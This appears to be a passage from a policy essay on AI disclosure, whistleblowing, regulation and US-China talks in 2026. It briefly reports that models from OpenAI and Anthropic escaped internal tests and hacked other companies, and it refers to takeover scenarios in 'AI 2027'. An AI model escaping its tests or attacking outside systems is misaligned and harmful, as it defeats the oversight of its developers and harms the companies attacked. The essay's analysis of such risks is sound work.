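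California officials could not have stopped OpenBrain from using Agent-4 either. SB 53 requires companies to report dangers and follow their published safety frameworks, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be. The fines are also small. They are capped at $1 million per violation, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI was taking in that much every 26 minutes.

There has been little time for enforcement. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. An early test in California came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the group had misread the framework. The group could make the accusation only because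 the framework was public, but the framework's vague wording made the accusation easier to dispute.

SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators. Publicity has also protected employees, including Kokotajlo. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. That May, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the shares of former employees who did not sign. Within a week, the company said it would not do so and released most former employees from the agreements.

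Few cases of this kind are clearer. OpenAI had used these terms for years and dropped them within days of the report, so *s*₀ must have been low. But changing the terms cost it little money and did not reduce its lead over competitors.

### A resignation with 100 million views

On 8 or 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, where he worked on the early stages of training AI models. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), his main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities without human help. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his shares, which makes it harder to accuse him of talking up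 the company's value.

Coxon disclosed nothing new about a particular model. The most newsworthy information came in a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling much smarter AI. He also put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

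Fortune (2026) compares the reaction to Coxon's September post with the reaction to earlier resignations. More than 100 million people or accounts viewed Coxon's post within days. Jan Leike posted what the magazine calls a nearly identical message when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and it had 6.1 million views. A warning by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million in two days. By these counts, Coxon's post drew over 16 times as much attention as Leike's and about 100 times as much as Sharma's.

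The content of a disclosure therefore can't explain most of the reaction to it. One explanation is Hubinger's reply, since a senior employee who still works at the company is hard to dismiss as disgruntled. Another is that, by September, the summer's events had given many people a reason to think Coxon might be right. In July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from internal tests and hacked other companies, and people across the United States protested against data centres, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes. An open letter that month also called for control over the pace of AI development.

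Within days three senators were backing a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk. One of them, Ted Cruz, had earlier tried to stop the states from regulating AI and lost 99 to 1. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with bringing the senators together. That is plausible, but bills take time to draft, so the post may have sped up work already under way. The article also reports that more than 150 AI bills came before one recent Congress and none became law.

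The companies changed their behaviour less. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described them as going at full speed while practically begging for regulation or a global pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (15 September 2026) reports both Coxon's resignation and the release of a new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. By mid-October, six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House. The attention may have encouraged them to sign, but companies also like voluntary accords because they can make a law seem less necessary.

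Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, which may lead to more disclosure. Fortune (2026) notes that the law will require them to describe the risks of their business to investors, perhaps including existential ones. A company that plays down a risk can face shareholder lawsuits, which could cost it more than a $1 million fine. But these risk disclosures usually list every conceivable risk in general terms, so they are unlikely to contain the kind of evidence that METR looks for.

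### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

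Publicity has revealed this dispute but not settled it, because outsiders can't see what the researchers sent or which rules applied to it. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if the company's account is accurate, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the rules allow will avoid saying even some things that are allowed.

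The case also shows a gap in the law. If a company invites an evaluator in, its employees need to know what they may tell the evaluator, and this is unclear under a law that protects only reports to officials and managers. A government could easily fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list of people whom employees may inform. The company could still forbid its staff to hand over model weights or algorithmic secrets.

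### Decisions based on private knowledge

Some of the quickest government decisions of 2026 did not depend on public debate. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June, and within days the US government ordered it to restrict access, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The government lifted the order on 30 June. It also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials were mainly reacting to what the models could do, which supports the lesson from RAND's exercises that informing the government can matter more than informing everyone.

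It is harder to tell whether public knowledge changed decisions about the cryptography findings. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in the methods that protect data and communications, and the companies told the government. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

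The public now knows that the weaknesses exist but not what they are. This helps attackers a little, because they now know a search is worthwhile. It also helps defenders, since banks and software companies can start preparing to replace old encryption. Publishing the details before they replace it would be dangerous. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

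The agency's request has more than one possible motive. The agency protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so it could want to keep weaknesses secret in order to use them. Without outside scrutiny, the public can't tell which motive is stronger. An independent committee with security clearances could review such requests and publish how many there were and how long each finding stayed secret.

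If all research had been fully transparent, outsiders could have requested reports on this work unless regulators had recognised the danger first. Delaying publication of findings like these seems necessary even to someone who generally favours openness.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are now talking about AI, though not yet about slowing it down. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI safety. In July, former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a good argument for Washington, but it is public, so Chinese officials can read it too, and Coe and Vaynman give what a rival could learn as the reason for a state to avoid such contacts.

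On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries held the dialogue as part of trade talks. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that at the White House that week, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs.

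The two leaders then agreed on regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout.

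Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue there would involve sharing methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes beyond the November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the new pledge will work. A human who approves whatever an AI recommends would satisfy the pledge, and American officials do roughly that in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

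The rivalry continued that week. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying that the pledge has "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies need to keep their lead. He expects Trump and Xi to meet again in mid-December, in Miami.

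The governments had agreed to these talks four months before Coxon's resignation, so the resignation cannot have started them. It may have made the incident channel more attractive to Trump, who met Xi two weeks after the post spread. But Bessent had other reasons to want the channel, including cyberattacks that he blames on Chinese models, and the channel does not slow either country down.

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement among countries that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, a danger that Coxon had made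 famous in September.

The compact is only a proposal, but it would make disclosure an international commitment, which neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered so far. Burnham has also used it to explain the delay to a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come first.

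### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules was preferred by 80%, and faster development by 9%.

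That question presents slower progress as a drawback of having rules, so it doesn't show that 80% want a slowdown for its own sake. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, asked more directly in a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In that survey, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

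Both polls came before the events of 2026, so they can't show how much those events changed opinion. But they show that a large majority already preferred caution when Coxon's post appeared, so public ignorance probably wasn't the main obstacle to a slowdown. Neither question covered what the United States should do if China kept going, although the president faces that choice in *AI 2027*.

Politicians also can't tell from polls on an issue how people will vote. Most Americans who voted on the nuclear freeze supported it, but two years later most voters re-elected Reagan, who opposed it. AI may be starting to affect elections, because candidates who backed regulation did well in the November 2026 midterms, according to the Center for AI Safety. But the Center itself supports regulation, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway, so the results are weak evidence of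 concern about AI.

### Who read *AI 2027*, and did it matter?

Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Vice President JD Vance is its most powerful known reader. He mentioned it in an interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025, a month after it came out. Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if America paused and China did not, Americans might come under the power of Chinese AI.

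This argument wins in the race ending. Vance still saw it as the main difficulty after reading a story in which it leads to human extinction. He probably didn't get the idea from the story, since he had already told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. But a reader who trusts the scenario's two-month gap has a new reason to fear falling behind.

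American policy did not become more cautious for about a year. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Its attitude changed in 2026, and that July Axios described it as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. Public knowledge explains this timing less well than an event in April 2026, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its skill at hacking. Officials could then see a danger for themselves.

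No government decision can be confidently attributed to *AI 2027*. It may have had effects that are harder to trace, such as giving officials a way to interpret Mythos when it arrived, or helping Kokotajlo get invited to speak to senators in September. Kokotajlo also has modest expectations for the sequel. He told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen.
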